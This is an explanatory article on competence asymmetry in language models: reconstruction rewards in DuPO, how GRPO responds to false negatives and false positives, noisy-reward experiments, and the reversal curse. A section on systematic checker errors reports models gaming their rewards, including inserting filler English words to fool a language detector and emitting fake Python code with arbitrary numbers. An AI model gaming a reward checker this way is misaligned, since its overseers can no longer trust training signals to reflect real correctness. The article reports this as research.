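# When a language model is better at a task than at its inverse, and what this does to self-supervised rewards

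## Forward tasks, inverse tasks and rewards without labels

Competence asymmetry is a difference between how well a language model performs a task and how well it performs the inverse task. Many of the tasks people give language models have an inverse. The inverse of translating English into German is translating German into English, and the inverse of solving a problem is writing a problem that fits a given solution. The asymmetry matters because some developers use the inverse task to grade a model's work on the forward task during training, and a model that is bad at the inverse task then gives low grades to good work.

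*DuPO* (She, Bao and colleagues, 2025) named the problem "bidirectional competence asymmetry". DuPO is a training method in which the model has to recover one missing part of a problem instead of the whole. The paper came from ByteDance Seed, ByteDance's AI research group, and Nanjing University. It first appeared in August 2025, and the machine-learning conference ICLR published a revised version in 2026.

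### Where a reward comes from

Developers refine a language model by reinforcement learning. The model writes an output, a scoring rule gives it a number (the reward), and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. The model can only get better at what the reward measures, so developers put a good deal of effort into obtaining rewards that measure the right thing.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward is based on which outputs human raters prefer. Raters cost money and disagree with one another. For mathematics, developers can instead compare the model's final answer with a stored correct answer, which is the simplest form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). This removes the rater, but somebody still has to obtain the correct answers, and in translation no single stored answer covers all the good ones. Another model can also rate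 the outputs. In the conference version of their paper, She, Bao and colleagues (2026) object that this only replaces dependence on human labels with dependence on a teacher model or on written rules, and that models acting as judges have their own biases, such as sensitivity to the order in which two responses appear.

This is why there is interest in rewards that need neither labels nor answer keys, but they have a poor record compared with rewards based on correct answers. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) compared several kinds of reward on two families of models and found that rewards based on correct answers gave the largest improvements in every domain tested. Two methods that let a model reward itself did consistently worse than external rewards: majority voting, which counts the most common answer among samples as right, and entropy minimisation, which favours outputs the model is confident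 about. How much noise in the reward a model could tolerate depended on how well the model already suited the task. Neither self-rewarding method runs a task backwards, so the result does not carry over directly to rewards that do. It still suggests treating any label-free reward as a substitute for missing labels and checking how often it is wrong.

### The round trip and its reward

To score a translation by round trip, a developer has the model translate an English sentence into German, has a model translate the German back into English, and compares the result with the original sentence. If the two agree, the German presumably preserved the meaning, because the backward step had only the German to work from. The developer needs English sentences, which are easy to get, but no German reference translations.

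Here, the translation into German is the forward task, the one the developer wants to train or test. The translation back is the inverse task, which goes from the forward task's output to all or part of its input. The literature mostly calls them the primal and dual tasks. *Dual Supervised Learning* (2017) defines them as a map from a space X to a space Y and a map from Y to X. Its examples include classifying an image and generating one from a class label, and detecting a sentence's sentiment and writing a sentence with a given sentiment. In that framework, the model learns a probability distribution over inputs given an output. This requires less than returning the exact input, which is impossible when the input was a particular photograph and the output is only the label "cat".

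An inverse task also differs from judging whether an output is right. A judge sees both the input and the output and returns a verdict, while a model doing the inverse task has to produce an input, or part of one, that it has not seen. The word "dual" can mislead here, because *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment* (2026) uses it for judging and ranking candidate programs.

The score from a round trip is a reconstruction reward. She and colleagues write it as

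r(x, y) ∝ exp(−λ · d(x, T_d(y)))

In this formula, x is the input and y is the model's output for it. T_d is the inverse task (the subscript stands for "dual"), so T_d(y) is the reconstructed input. The function d measures the distance between the original input and the reconstruction, and is zero when they match. The developer chooses d to suit the domain, and also chooses the positive number λ, which sets how sharply the reward falls as the distance grows. The exponential has its highest value, 1, when the distance is zero, and is near 0 when the distance is large. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the formula doesn't fix the reward's overall scale.

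For mathematics, the distance can be 0 if the recovered number equals the original and 1 otherwise. With λ set to 3, for example, the reward is 1 for a match and about 0.05 for a mismatch.

This formula doesn't include the correct answer. A developer who trains on it assumes that the inverse task often recovers x when y is right and rarely does when y is wrong. An output's recovery rate is the probability that the inverse task recovers the input from it. A false negative is a correct output that receives a low reward, and a false positive is a wrong output that receives a high reward. With a yes-or-no distance, a correct output with a recovery rate of 0.7 becomes a false negative three times in ten.

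### Missing information and missing competence

She et al. call two tasks a dual pair only if doing the first and then the second recovers every input to within a tolerance ε. Tasks can fail this condition because the output lacks the information needed to recover the input, or because the model fails to use that information even though the output contains it.

Their example of missing information is a problem about a box with 3 red and 5 blue balls, which asks for the total. The forward task gives 8. The inverse task cannot recover the original problem from 8, because 8 is also the answer to "What is 10 − 2?", to a question about the atomic number of oxygen, and to countless other questions. Such a task is called non-invertible because its output does not contain enough information to determine its input. Even a perfect model would have to guess, so more training on the inverse task would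 not help.

In competence asymmetry, the output contains enough information to recover the input, but the model is worse at recovering the input than at producing the output. For example, 53 and 61 are both prime, so their product, 3,233, determines them, apart from their order. Multiplying them on paper is quick, but finding them from the product means trying one prime after another. A model might well get nearly every such product right and many of the factorisations wrong. A reconstruction reward would then penalise correct products because the model failed to factorise them.

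When information is missing, the developer has to change the inverse task, either by giving back some of the input or by asking for less of it, whereas missing competence can be fixed by using a better model for the inverse task. Earlier work on dual learning commonly used separate models for the two directions. She and colleagues argue that this merely sidesteps the imbalance, since the two tasks differ in nature and complexity whichever model performs them. That seems right for factoring but less convincing for translation, where a stronger German-to-English model would remove many of the bad grades, though the developer would again depend on a teacher model.

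### The fox sentence, scored with BLEU

She and colleagues illustrate competence asymmetry with the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", which contains every letter of the alphabet. The model correctly translates it into German, using "schnelle" for "quick". The inverse task then returns "The fast brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". The reward for the German translation goes down because the returned English differs from the original, even though the German was correct.

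How far it goes down depends on how distance is measured. For translation, She and colleagues propose BLEU, a standard measure of how many word sequences two texts share. *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) describes the calculation. For each sequence length from one to four words, one finds the fraction of sequences in the new text that also occur in the reference text, counting a repeated sequence at most as often as it occurs in the reference. BLEU is the geometric mean of the four fractions (the fourth root of their product), multiplied by a penalty if the new text is too short. The two fox sentences have nine words each, so the penalty does not apply.

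| Length of sequence | Sequences in the returned sentence | Also in the original | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 9 | 8 | 8/9 |
| 2 words | 8 | 6 | 6/8 |
| 3 words | 7 | 5 | 5/7 |
| 4 words | 6 | 4 | 4/6 |

The product of the four fractions is about 0.317, and its fourth root is about 0.75, or 75 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. One harmless synonym has lowered the score by a quarter. If the inverse task had kept "quick" but returned "leaps" for "jumps", the score would have been about 60, because a change in the middle of the sentence breaks more of the longer sequences. BLEU measures similarity, so the reward formula needs something like 1 minus BLEU as its distance. The fox sentence then has a distance of 0.25, and with λ at 5 its reward is about 0.29, compared with 1 for a word-for-word return.

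Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to pool the counts over a whole test corpus, and they allowed several reference translations because good translators choose different words. Used that way on Chinese-to-English output from three systems and two human translators, BLEU correlated with human judgments at 0.96 to 0.99. A reconstruction reward loses both safeguards because it applies BLEU to one sentence at a time, with the original input as the only reference.

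The fox example is also a less pure case of weak competence than She and colleagues suggest. "Schnell" can mean "quick" or "fast", and the German sentence does not show which word the English had. An excellent translator might write "fast", and could reliably recover "quick" only by recognising the famous sentence, but most sentences are not famous. Part of the loss is therefore missing information, and part comes from a distance measure that counts a synonym as an error. A measure of meaning would probably have put the returned sentence within tolerance.

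The same doubt applies to a real case that She and colleagues report. They compared two Chinese translations of an English sentence about the West losing touch with its Greek roots as knowledge of Greek declined. Translated back into English, the first matched the original almost word for word, with a BLEU score of 82.07. The second scored 16.11, with "understanding of the Greek language gradually fades" in place of "knowledge of Greek declined". They read the low score as a sign of semantic drift and poor translation, but the returned English means nearly the same as the original. The clearest change is from past to present tense, and Chinese verbs do not mark tense. The second translation also scored lower against a human reference, 28.65 to 45.85, but that score is also BLEU, computed with only one reference. The second translation may be worse, but the 66-point gap in round-trip scores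 is weak evidence of that.

### What GRPO does with the rewards

The DuPO experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for its DeepSeekMath model. For each input, the model samples a group of 16 outputs, and each output receives a reward. An output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes the output more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. (The full algorithm also limits how far a single update can move the model.) *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage therefore depends only on how an output compares with the others from the same prompt.

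*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out the common binary reward, which is 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. Suppose 4 of 16 outputs earn a 1. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the four get an advantage of about +1.73 each and the other twelve about −0.58 each. If all 16 earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

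Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, any reward with only two values gives the same advantages, whether the values are 1 and 0 or 1 and 0.05. With a yes-or-no distance, λ and the constant behind the ∝ sign therefore make no difference, and the reconstruction reward can be written as 1 for a successful round trip and 0 for a failed one. With a graded distance such as 1 minus BLEU, λ still matters, because it changes how far apart the rewards in a group are. In both cases the advantages depend only on the rewards, so a correct output that is among the twelve because its round trip failed gets the same −0.58 as the wrong ones.

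### A gap that nobody had measured

DuPO's main example of competence asymmetry is that models are strong at solving mathematical problems and weak at generating problems from solutions. DuPO cites no earlier work for this claim and reports no test of it. It plots "forward" and "backward" accuracy over the course of training, but the backward accuracy is for questions about a single hidden number, filtered beforehand for suitability, and does not measure whether a model can write a problem from its solution. In an online summary, She and colleagues repeat the example and add that the resulting feedback "penalizes correct outputs", again without giving a number. Their conference poster instead illustrates the asymmetry with a model that is good at translating into English and weak at translating out of it.

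The mathematical example is also awkward because the paper uses it to illustrate missing information, since one cannot recover a problem from its solution. A model given only answers would almost always fail to produce the original problems, and those failures would not measure its competence. A fair test has to provide enough information in the inverse task to determine the input, then count successes in both directions on the same items. It should also allow for the inverse task being easier, since the definition doesn't require it to be harder.

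Such gaps plausibly exist in some tasks, but it takes experiments in more than one domain to learn whether they are large in the tasks where developers would want a reconstruction reward. Tasks involving recalled facts, chemical reactions and computer programs differ in how much of the input the output preserves, how strictly a reconstruction can be compared with the original, and how much training a model has had in each direction.

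## How a weak inverse task penalises correct outputs

With a yes-or-no reconstruction reward, an output passes if the model recovers the original input from it. The effect on training depends mainly on s, the share of correct outputs that pass, and f, the share of wrong outputs that pass. A perfect check has s = 1 and f = 0. A weak inverse task lowers s, so more correct outputs fail.

### What being correct is worth

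Suppose a share a of the model's outputs for one input is correct, and a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0. The average reward is then

m = a·s + (1 − a)·f

Correct outputs receive an average reward of s, which is (1 − a)(s − f) above the mean reward m, and wrong outputs receive f, which is a(s − f) below it. The gap between the two is s − f, whatever the share a of correct outputs. The training signal weakens as s falls towards f, and at s = f the reward carries no information about correctness. If f is larger than s, training makes wrong outputs more likely.

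GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which for a yes-or-no reward is σ = √(m(1 − m)). In a large group, the average advantage of correct outputs therefore exceeds that of wrong outputs by (s − f)/σ. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive this result for imperfect checkers in general. They write s − f as J, for Youden's index, which measures how well a yes-or-no test separates two groups.

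Wrong outputs that pass also do more damage when s is low. An f of 0.1 reduces the signal by a ninth when s is 0.9, but by two thirds when s is 0.15. Weakness in the inverse task should not by itself raise f, since a model that cannot work back from a correct output will seldom recover the input from a wrong one. But some wrong outputs make the inverse task easy, as when a model that should translate a sentence copies it unchanged. If correct translations rarely pass, such copies can easily receive more reward than correct translations do.

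### One group of 16 outputs

The table is for a group of 16 outputs, 8 of them correct. In the first four rows f is 0, so no wrong output passes, but some do in the last row.

| Outputs that pass | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail | Average for correct outputs | Average for wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 8 correct ones | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 6 of the 8 correct ones | +1.29 | −0.77 | +0.77 | −0.77 |
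| 1 of the 8 correct ones | +3.87 | −0.26 | +0.26 | −0.26 |
| None | none pass | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 correct and 4 wrong | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.26 | +0.26 |

When 6 of the 8 correct outputs pass, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. The 6 get an advantage of +1.29, more than they would under a perfect check. The other 2 correct outputs get −0.77, the same as the 8 wrong outputs. Correct outputs still have a higher average advantage than wrong ones, so training favours them overall, but it also makes 2 of them less likely.

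Now let s be 0.11, close to the backward accuracy in one test of recovering missing numbers. All 8 correct outputs fail with probability 0.89⁸, or about 39%, and the group then provides no training signal. In another 39% of groups, exactly one correct output passes. It gets +3.87, while the other seven correct outputs get −0.26, the same as the wrong ones. Averaged over all outcomes, the gap between correct and wrong outputs is about 0.38, roughly a fifth of the gap of 2 under a perfect check. Most of that remaining signal comes from the few correct outputs that happened to pass.

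False negatives matter more as the model improves. If 15 of 16 outputs are correct, a perfect check gives the wrong one an advantage of −3.87, so training pushes strongly against it. If the check fails 5 of the 15 correct outputs, the wrong output and those 5 each get an advantage of only −1.29. Rad and colleagues find the same effect in their equations, where the share of wrong outputs late in training falls in proportion to 1/t² (t is training time) if the checker accepts every correct output, but only in proportion to 1/t if it sometimes rejects one.

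### The triangle problem

She et al. report how often a model could recover a hidden number in one geometry problem. A triangle ABC has a circumradius of 13 (the radius of the circle through its corners) and an inradius of 6 (the radius of the circle that touches all three sides from inside). The line from A to the centre of the inner circle is perpendicular to the line joining the two centres. The problem asks for AB · AC, which is 468. The inverse task hides either the 13 or the 6 and asks the model to find it from a proposed answer. The model found the hidden number in 69.1% of attempts when given 468, and in none when given the wrong answers 108 and 312.

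The zeros are expected from the geometry. In any triangle of this kind, AB · AC is six times the product of the circumradius and the inradius, which here is 6 × 13 × 6 = 468. Correct reasoning from the wrong answer, 312, gives an inradius of 4 instead of 6. A wrong answer can pass only if the model makes a second mistake that cancels the first.

For this problem, f is about 0 and s is about 0.69, so a single inverse attempt rejects the correct answer about 31% of the time. She and colleagues do not say how many attempts the figure is based on, though a simple share that rounds to 69.1% needs at least 55. They also do not say how often the same model finds 468, so the example gives a recovery rate but not the size of a competence gap. A single problem chosen as an illustration is also a poor guide to typical rates.

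Averaging several inverse attempts makes the reward depend less on luck. One attempt gives 0 or 1, with a standard error (its typical distance from the true rate) of 0.46. The mean of eight attempts has a standard error of 0.16. For a correct output, all eight attempts fail less than once in 10,000 times, so nearly every correct output would score higher than every wrong one. She and colleagues use eight attempts when they choose among finished answers, but describe this as distinct from training. In mathematics, a developer could get much of the benefit without extra attempts, because all outputs that end in 468 lead to the same inverse question and could share the average of their attempts.

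A very weak inverse task needs far more attempts. At s = 0.11, all eight attempts fail 39% of the time, and it takes 40 to bring that rate below 1%.

Averaging over more attempts also cannot remove bias, so the reward for 468 settles near 0.69 instead of 1. The bias is harmless in this problem because it is the same for every correct output, and GRPO only compares outputs within the group. It does harm when some correct outputs have a higher recovery rate than others.

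### Random and systematic false negatives

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct. An error is systematic if its probability also depends on the question or on other features of the output, for example if a checker rejects correct answers in an unusual format. If every correct output has a recovery rate of 0.69, the false negatives are random. A model cannot learn to avoid them, and they mostly cancel out over many groups.

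Suppose instead that an English sentence has two kinds of correct German translation, literal ones with a recovery rate of 0.9 and idiomatic ones with a recovery rate of 0.5. A group contains eight of each. A perfect check would give all 16 the same reward and leave the model unchanged. The reconstruction reward averages 0.7, and the expected advantages are about +0.44 for a literal translation and −0.44 for an idiomatic one. Training therefore makes idiomatic translations rarer, even though they are correct. As they disappear, the average reward rises from 0.7 towards 0.9, so the training chart appears to show the model improving.

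Averaging the reward over eight inverse attempts, instead of using one, makes this worse. Rewards then cluster around 0.9 for literal translations and 0.5 for idiomatic ones, with less random variation, so the difference is clearer. The expected advantages grow to about +0.81 and −0.81, which nearly doubles the push against idiomatic translations.

The effect is easy to miss early in training, when many outputs are wrong. If the group contains four literal, four idiomatic and eight wrong translations, and f is 0, the expected advantages are about +1.15, +0.31 and −0.73. Both kinds of correct translation become more likely, but the literal kind does so faster. An idiomatic translation has a positive expected advantage only while the group's average reward is below 0.5. Once the model improves enough to push the average above 0.5, training makes idiomatic translations less likely.

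Recovery rates can also differ between inputs. Inputs with low recovery rates produce more groups in which no output passes, so the model learns less from them, although this does not favour one correct output over another in the same group. These inputs may well be the hard ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that one checker that works without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

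### Experiments with random errors

Several groups have injected errors at known rates into rewards from ordinary answer checkers and unit tests, where they could still measure true accuracy. Nobody appears to have done this with a reconstruction reward, but GRPO treats a reward of 0 the same way whatever caused it, so the results should carry over to the extent that the errors are similar.

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, to write Python programs. They graded each program with unit tests, then flipped the verdicts at chosen rates. They used GRPO with groups of eight and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first try. The table gives its accuracy after training, with the error rates written as s and f.

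| s | f | s − f | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The results follow the order that s − f predicts, with a large reversal at the bottom. Training in the reversed setting may also have lengthened the responses, which would have added to the damage because the software gives a reward of 0 to any response over the length limit. The result for s = 0.3 and f = 0 is mildly encouraging for weak inverse tasks. Although the checker rejected 70% of correct programs, training still achieved about 40% of the improvement seen with a perfect checker.

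False negatives did less harm than false positives at the same s − f of 0.3. Rad and colleagues' formula for the advantage gap explains this better than the late-training rates they connect it to, which are slower with false negatives and so would suggest the opposite. When 13% of outputs are correct, as at the start of this training, (s − f)/σ is about 1.6 with false negatives and 0.7 with false positives. The difference is smaller, but still present, in groups of only eight. A low recovery rate therefore does comparatively little harm while the model is mostly wrong, and more once it is mostly right.

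Rad and colleagues summarise their theory as "rate, not fate", meaning that if s − f is positive, errors slow training but don't change its final result. Their runs stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisy settings still behind, and they say they are agnostic about the eventual result. The theory also assumes that nothing holds the model near its starting point. Many developers add a penalty for drifting from the original model. With that penalty, the same equations give a final accuracy that depends on s − f, so longer training would not close the gap.

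Egashira and colleagues used arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and tested them on 500 new problems. Before this training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2% of the problems, respectively.

| What the checker did | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Made no errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejected 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
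| Rejected 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepted 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepted 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |

They conclude that random errors delay training but have little effect on final performance. Qwen lost 1.5 points when the checker rejected half its correct answers, which fits this conclusion, but OLMo's 13.5-point drop in the same setting fits it poorly. OLMo might have caught up with more training steps, but the experiment does not show that.

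The effect of errors also depends on whether they affect single outputs or whole groups. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained two models on short Python problems and flipped test results at a rate of 10%. Qwen3 8B's final score was 0.884 without errors, 0.883 when they flipped all results in a group, and 0.863 when they flipped results for single outputs. GLM4 9B's final scores in the same three conditions were 0.884, 0.895 and 0.835. Most settings had only one or two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

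If whole groups have their rewards flipped at a 10% rate, nine groups in ten keep correct advantages and one has every advantage reversed. Flipping the rewards of single outputs puts errors into most groups. An inverse task's failures resemble flips of single outputs if the developer runs the task separately for each output. If the developer runs it once per distinct answer and reuses the result, all outputs that end in 468 pass or fail together. If f is 0, a failure then makes the group useless for training but doesn't reward any wrong output.

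Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. This is closer to a weak inverse task because the errors come from a model's limited ability. Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter grader, compared with 0.900 with real tests. Each result comes from one run, and the two graders differed in both the number and kinds of errors they made.

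The effect of reward errors also depends on the model being trained. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for 40% of questions and still trained Qwen2.5-7B to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 75.85% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, although s − f was still 0.4. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, so the literature probably overstates how well other models would tolerate errors.

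A developer who knew s and f could try to correct for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, show that (r − f)/(s − f), where r is the noisy reward, equals the true reward on average. Using this as the reward in GRPO has no effect, because it still takes only two values and GRPO's normalisation maps them to the same advantages as before. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their corrections after normalisation, and report accuracy close to that of training with error-free rewards. One version needs only the false negative rate, which they estimate by having a second model check a sample of rejected outputs. For a reconstruction reward, the second model would have to judge whether outputs are correct, which the round trip was meant to make unnecessary.

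### Experiments with systematic errors

Egashira and colleagues also tested a checker whose errors depended on the output. In one setting, it rejected correct answers containing the LaTeX code that opens a displayed formula, which was the most common format in error-free training. Both models stopped using the format and ended within one percentage point of their error-free accuracy (85.2% for Qwen and 93.0% for OLMo). When the checker instead rejected correct answers without that code, Qwen's accuracy again barely fell, but OLMo ended at 84.6%.

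In a more extreme setting, the checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Accuracy improved in both cases, after a delay.

Egashira and colleagues consider these results mild, and for arithmetic they are, because a sum is equally right in any format or language. The same adjustment is more harmful when the quality of an output depends partly on its style. If a model gives up idiomatic translation because literal translation passes more often, it has adapted just as Qwen did, but its translations are worse. A model can also adapt this way only if some kind of correct output passes. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a checker rejects everything from one domain, the model can learn nothing there.

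Systematic false positives did far more damage. When the checker accepted wrong answers within 10% of the true value, accuracy stalled at 69.2% for Qwen and 54.3% for OLMo. When it accepted any output containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3% and 54.3%. With the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% and 2.0%. The models had learned to write Python-like code, which they could not run, and state an arbitrary number as its result. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference between the two words to the reasoning that accompanied them, which was mostly sound in outputs that began with "Certainly" but not in those that mentioned Python.

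A weak inverse task mainly produces false negatives, but it also makes false positives easier to exploit. Egashira and colleagues trained models with a checker that accepted every correct answer, but the word "python" also triggered acceptance half the time. A model could earn twice as much by getting the sums right as by using the word. The models did not exploit it, and their accuracy stayed close to that of error-free training. If correct outputs pass only 11% of the time, however, a wrong kind of output that passes half the time is rewarded more than four times as often.

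Occasional use of a reliable checker helps, though how often it is needed depends on the error. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker at every tenth step, the runs that had stalled mostly recovered, but were slow. The "python" run still collapsed, and only using the checker at every second step prevented that.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the optimistic reading of the literature. They argue that an earlier finding of tolerance to wrong labels arose because many of those labels were correct. In their own tests, they used the model's wrong answers as the wrong labels. Gupta and Joshi report that average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. With such a label, the correct answer always fails and one particular wrong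 answer always passes, so the reward is reversed for that question even if s − f is well above zero over the whole dataset. A reconstruction reward could also be reversed wherever the model can work back to the input from a plausible mistake but not from the right answer.

### Gains from random rewards

If s equals f, the reward contains no information about correctness, so training should not improve the model on average, but some models improve anyway. Gupta and Joshi report that Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on correct answers. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

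Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues suspect GRPO's limit on update size, which may strengthen the model's existing habits, such as reasoning in code. Others suspect that the model had seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.60% of the problems, compared with 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B. On that view, training helps the model retrieve answers it has memorised. A third group holds that random rewards harm stronger models less because fewer of their outputs are wrong, so fewer wrong outputs are rewarded by chance.

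Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that none of these explanations is complete. They used two versions of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model. One was saved at the end of the main phase of its original training, and the other shortly after the start of the next phase, which used more carefully selected data. They trained both on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, 16 times each. When trained on responses written by the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. When trained on responses written by the later version, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 points respectively. The problems were synthetic, so memorised test answers cannot be the whole explanation. Both versions also received the same number of accidentally rewarded mistakes, so the quality of the responses cannot explain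 the difference between the versions.

The runs varied widely. In the setting with an average gain of 4.5 points, the best run raised the later version's score from 13.5% to 80.0%. Rad and colleagues' equations predict drift in no particular direction when s equals f, which fits the wide spread but not the positive average. Mao and colleagues think the later version already had abilities it was not using, and that some random updates happened to bring them out.

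A gain under a reconstruction reward is therefore weak evidence that the inverse task separates correct outputs from wrong ones. The model might have gained as much from random rewards, especially if it is a Qwen model tested on problems that predate it. A developer can check this by training the same model with random rewards that pass the same share of outputs, and repeating the runs enough times to see how much the results vary. The DuPO paper reports no such comparison. Gupta and Joshi recommend random-reward baselines, more than one family of models, and test problems newer than the models. They also recommend measuring a checker's error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. For a reconstruction reward, that means labelling a small sample of outputs as correct or wrong and counting how many of each pass.

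## Facts recalled in one direction only

Language models can name Mary Lee Pfeiffer when asked for Tom Cruise's mother, yet fail to name Tom Cruise when asked for her son. Both questions are about the same fact, which makes factual recall a good case for studying where competence asymmetry comes from. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot answer a question that starts from B and asks for A.

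### Invented directors and real parents

Berglund and colleagues wanted facts that no model could have seen, so they had GPT-4 invent people and descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They trained GPT-3 models further on 30 facts that put the name first and 30 that put the description first, each in 30 wordings. A third set of 30 facts appeared in both orders, so that the models could learn that such facts are reversible. The test questions covered the first two sets, in both directions and in new wordings. The largest GPT-3 model scored as follows.

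| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50% is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. The reverse failure was complete. Given a description, the model did not even assign the correct name more probability than a random name from the same data. Larger models, a larger dataset and different training settings did not help.

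The one exception was that models easily inferred that B is A when the prompt itself contained "A is B". The reversal curse therefore affects facts that a model has to recall from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). When a model translates a German sentence back into English, the German is in the prompt, but when it answers a reversed factual question, the prompt contains only "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and the model has to recall the link to Tom Cruise from its weights.

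In a second experiment, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities. It answered correctly 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked it for the child of each parent, and it succeeded for 33% of the pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. The reverse test included only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the forward direction, so the 33% should be compared with 100%, not 79%.

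This experiment is less conclusive than the first because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training data contained. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals, though Llama-1 models without any such training showed the same pattern. Some parents have several children, so part of the failure may come from missing information.

### Recall in later models

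The gap is much smaller in recent models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026). Direct questions asked for the item that comes later in the original passage, and reverse questions asked for the item that comes first. They counted only facts a model had "encoded", meaning it could complete the original passage. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of these facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Twelve of the 13 models did worse in reverse.

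Those figures are for answers without "thinking", the intermediate reasoning a model can write before it answers. With thinking, GPT-5's gap shrank from 9 points to 2. The improvement since 2023 is hard to measure exactly, because facts in Wikipedia are fairly prominent and other texts probably repeat many of them in both orders.

Calderon and colleagues also asked their questions in multiple-choice form. Reverse questions were then no harder than direct ones, and for nine models they were easier. The researchers conclude that models hold the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it in one.

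That conclusion goes further than the test supports. Suppose a model can name the Boardwalk club as the place where Oasis played its first gig, but cannot name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig there. If the options include Oasis, the model can recall where each band first played and pick the one that matches, which requires only the direct fact. Thinking might work the same way, with the model listing Manchester bands and checking each one. Calderon and colleagues prefer the explanation that thinking helps a model find a stored fact. As evidence, they report that in models built for thinking, it recovered 40–65% of encoded facts that the models could not recall directly, but at most 20% of facts that the models had not encoded. Checking candidates would produce the same pattern, since it also requires the model to have encoded the direct fact.

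### Training updates one direction at a time

Most language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains how this leads to the reversal curse. Training on "A is B" gives the model practice at predicting B from a context that contains A, but none at predicting A from a context that contains B, which the reverse question requires.

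Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, show the effect in a model simple enough to analyse completely. The model reads one token x and gives every possible next token y a score

l(y | x) = xᵀΘy

Here x and y are lists of numbers that represent the tokens, and Θ is a square table of weights. In the simplest case, each token has its own row and column, so the score for "John" after "Tom" is one entry and the score for "Tom" after "John" is another. Training on "Tom → John" raises the first entry but not the second. Zhu and colleagues prove that the error on the trained direction can become arbitrarily small while the error on the reverse stays large, even when the model has seen many other pairs in both orders.

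Zhu and colleagues point out that if a training rule always raised both entries, a model trained on "John is tall" would also learn to write "tall is John".

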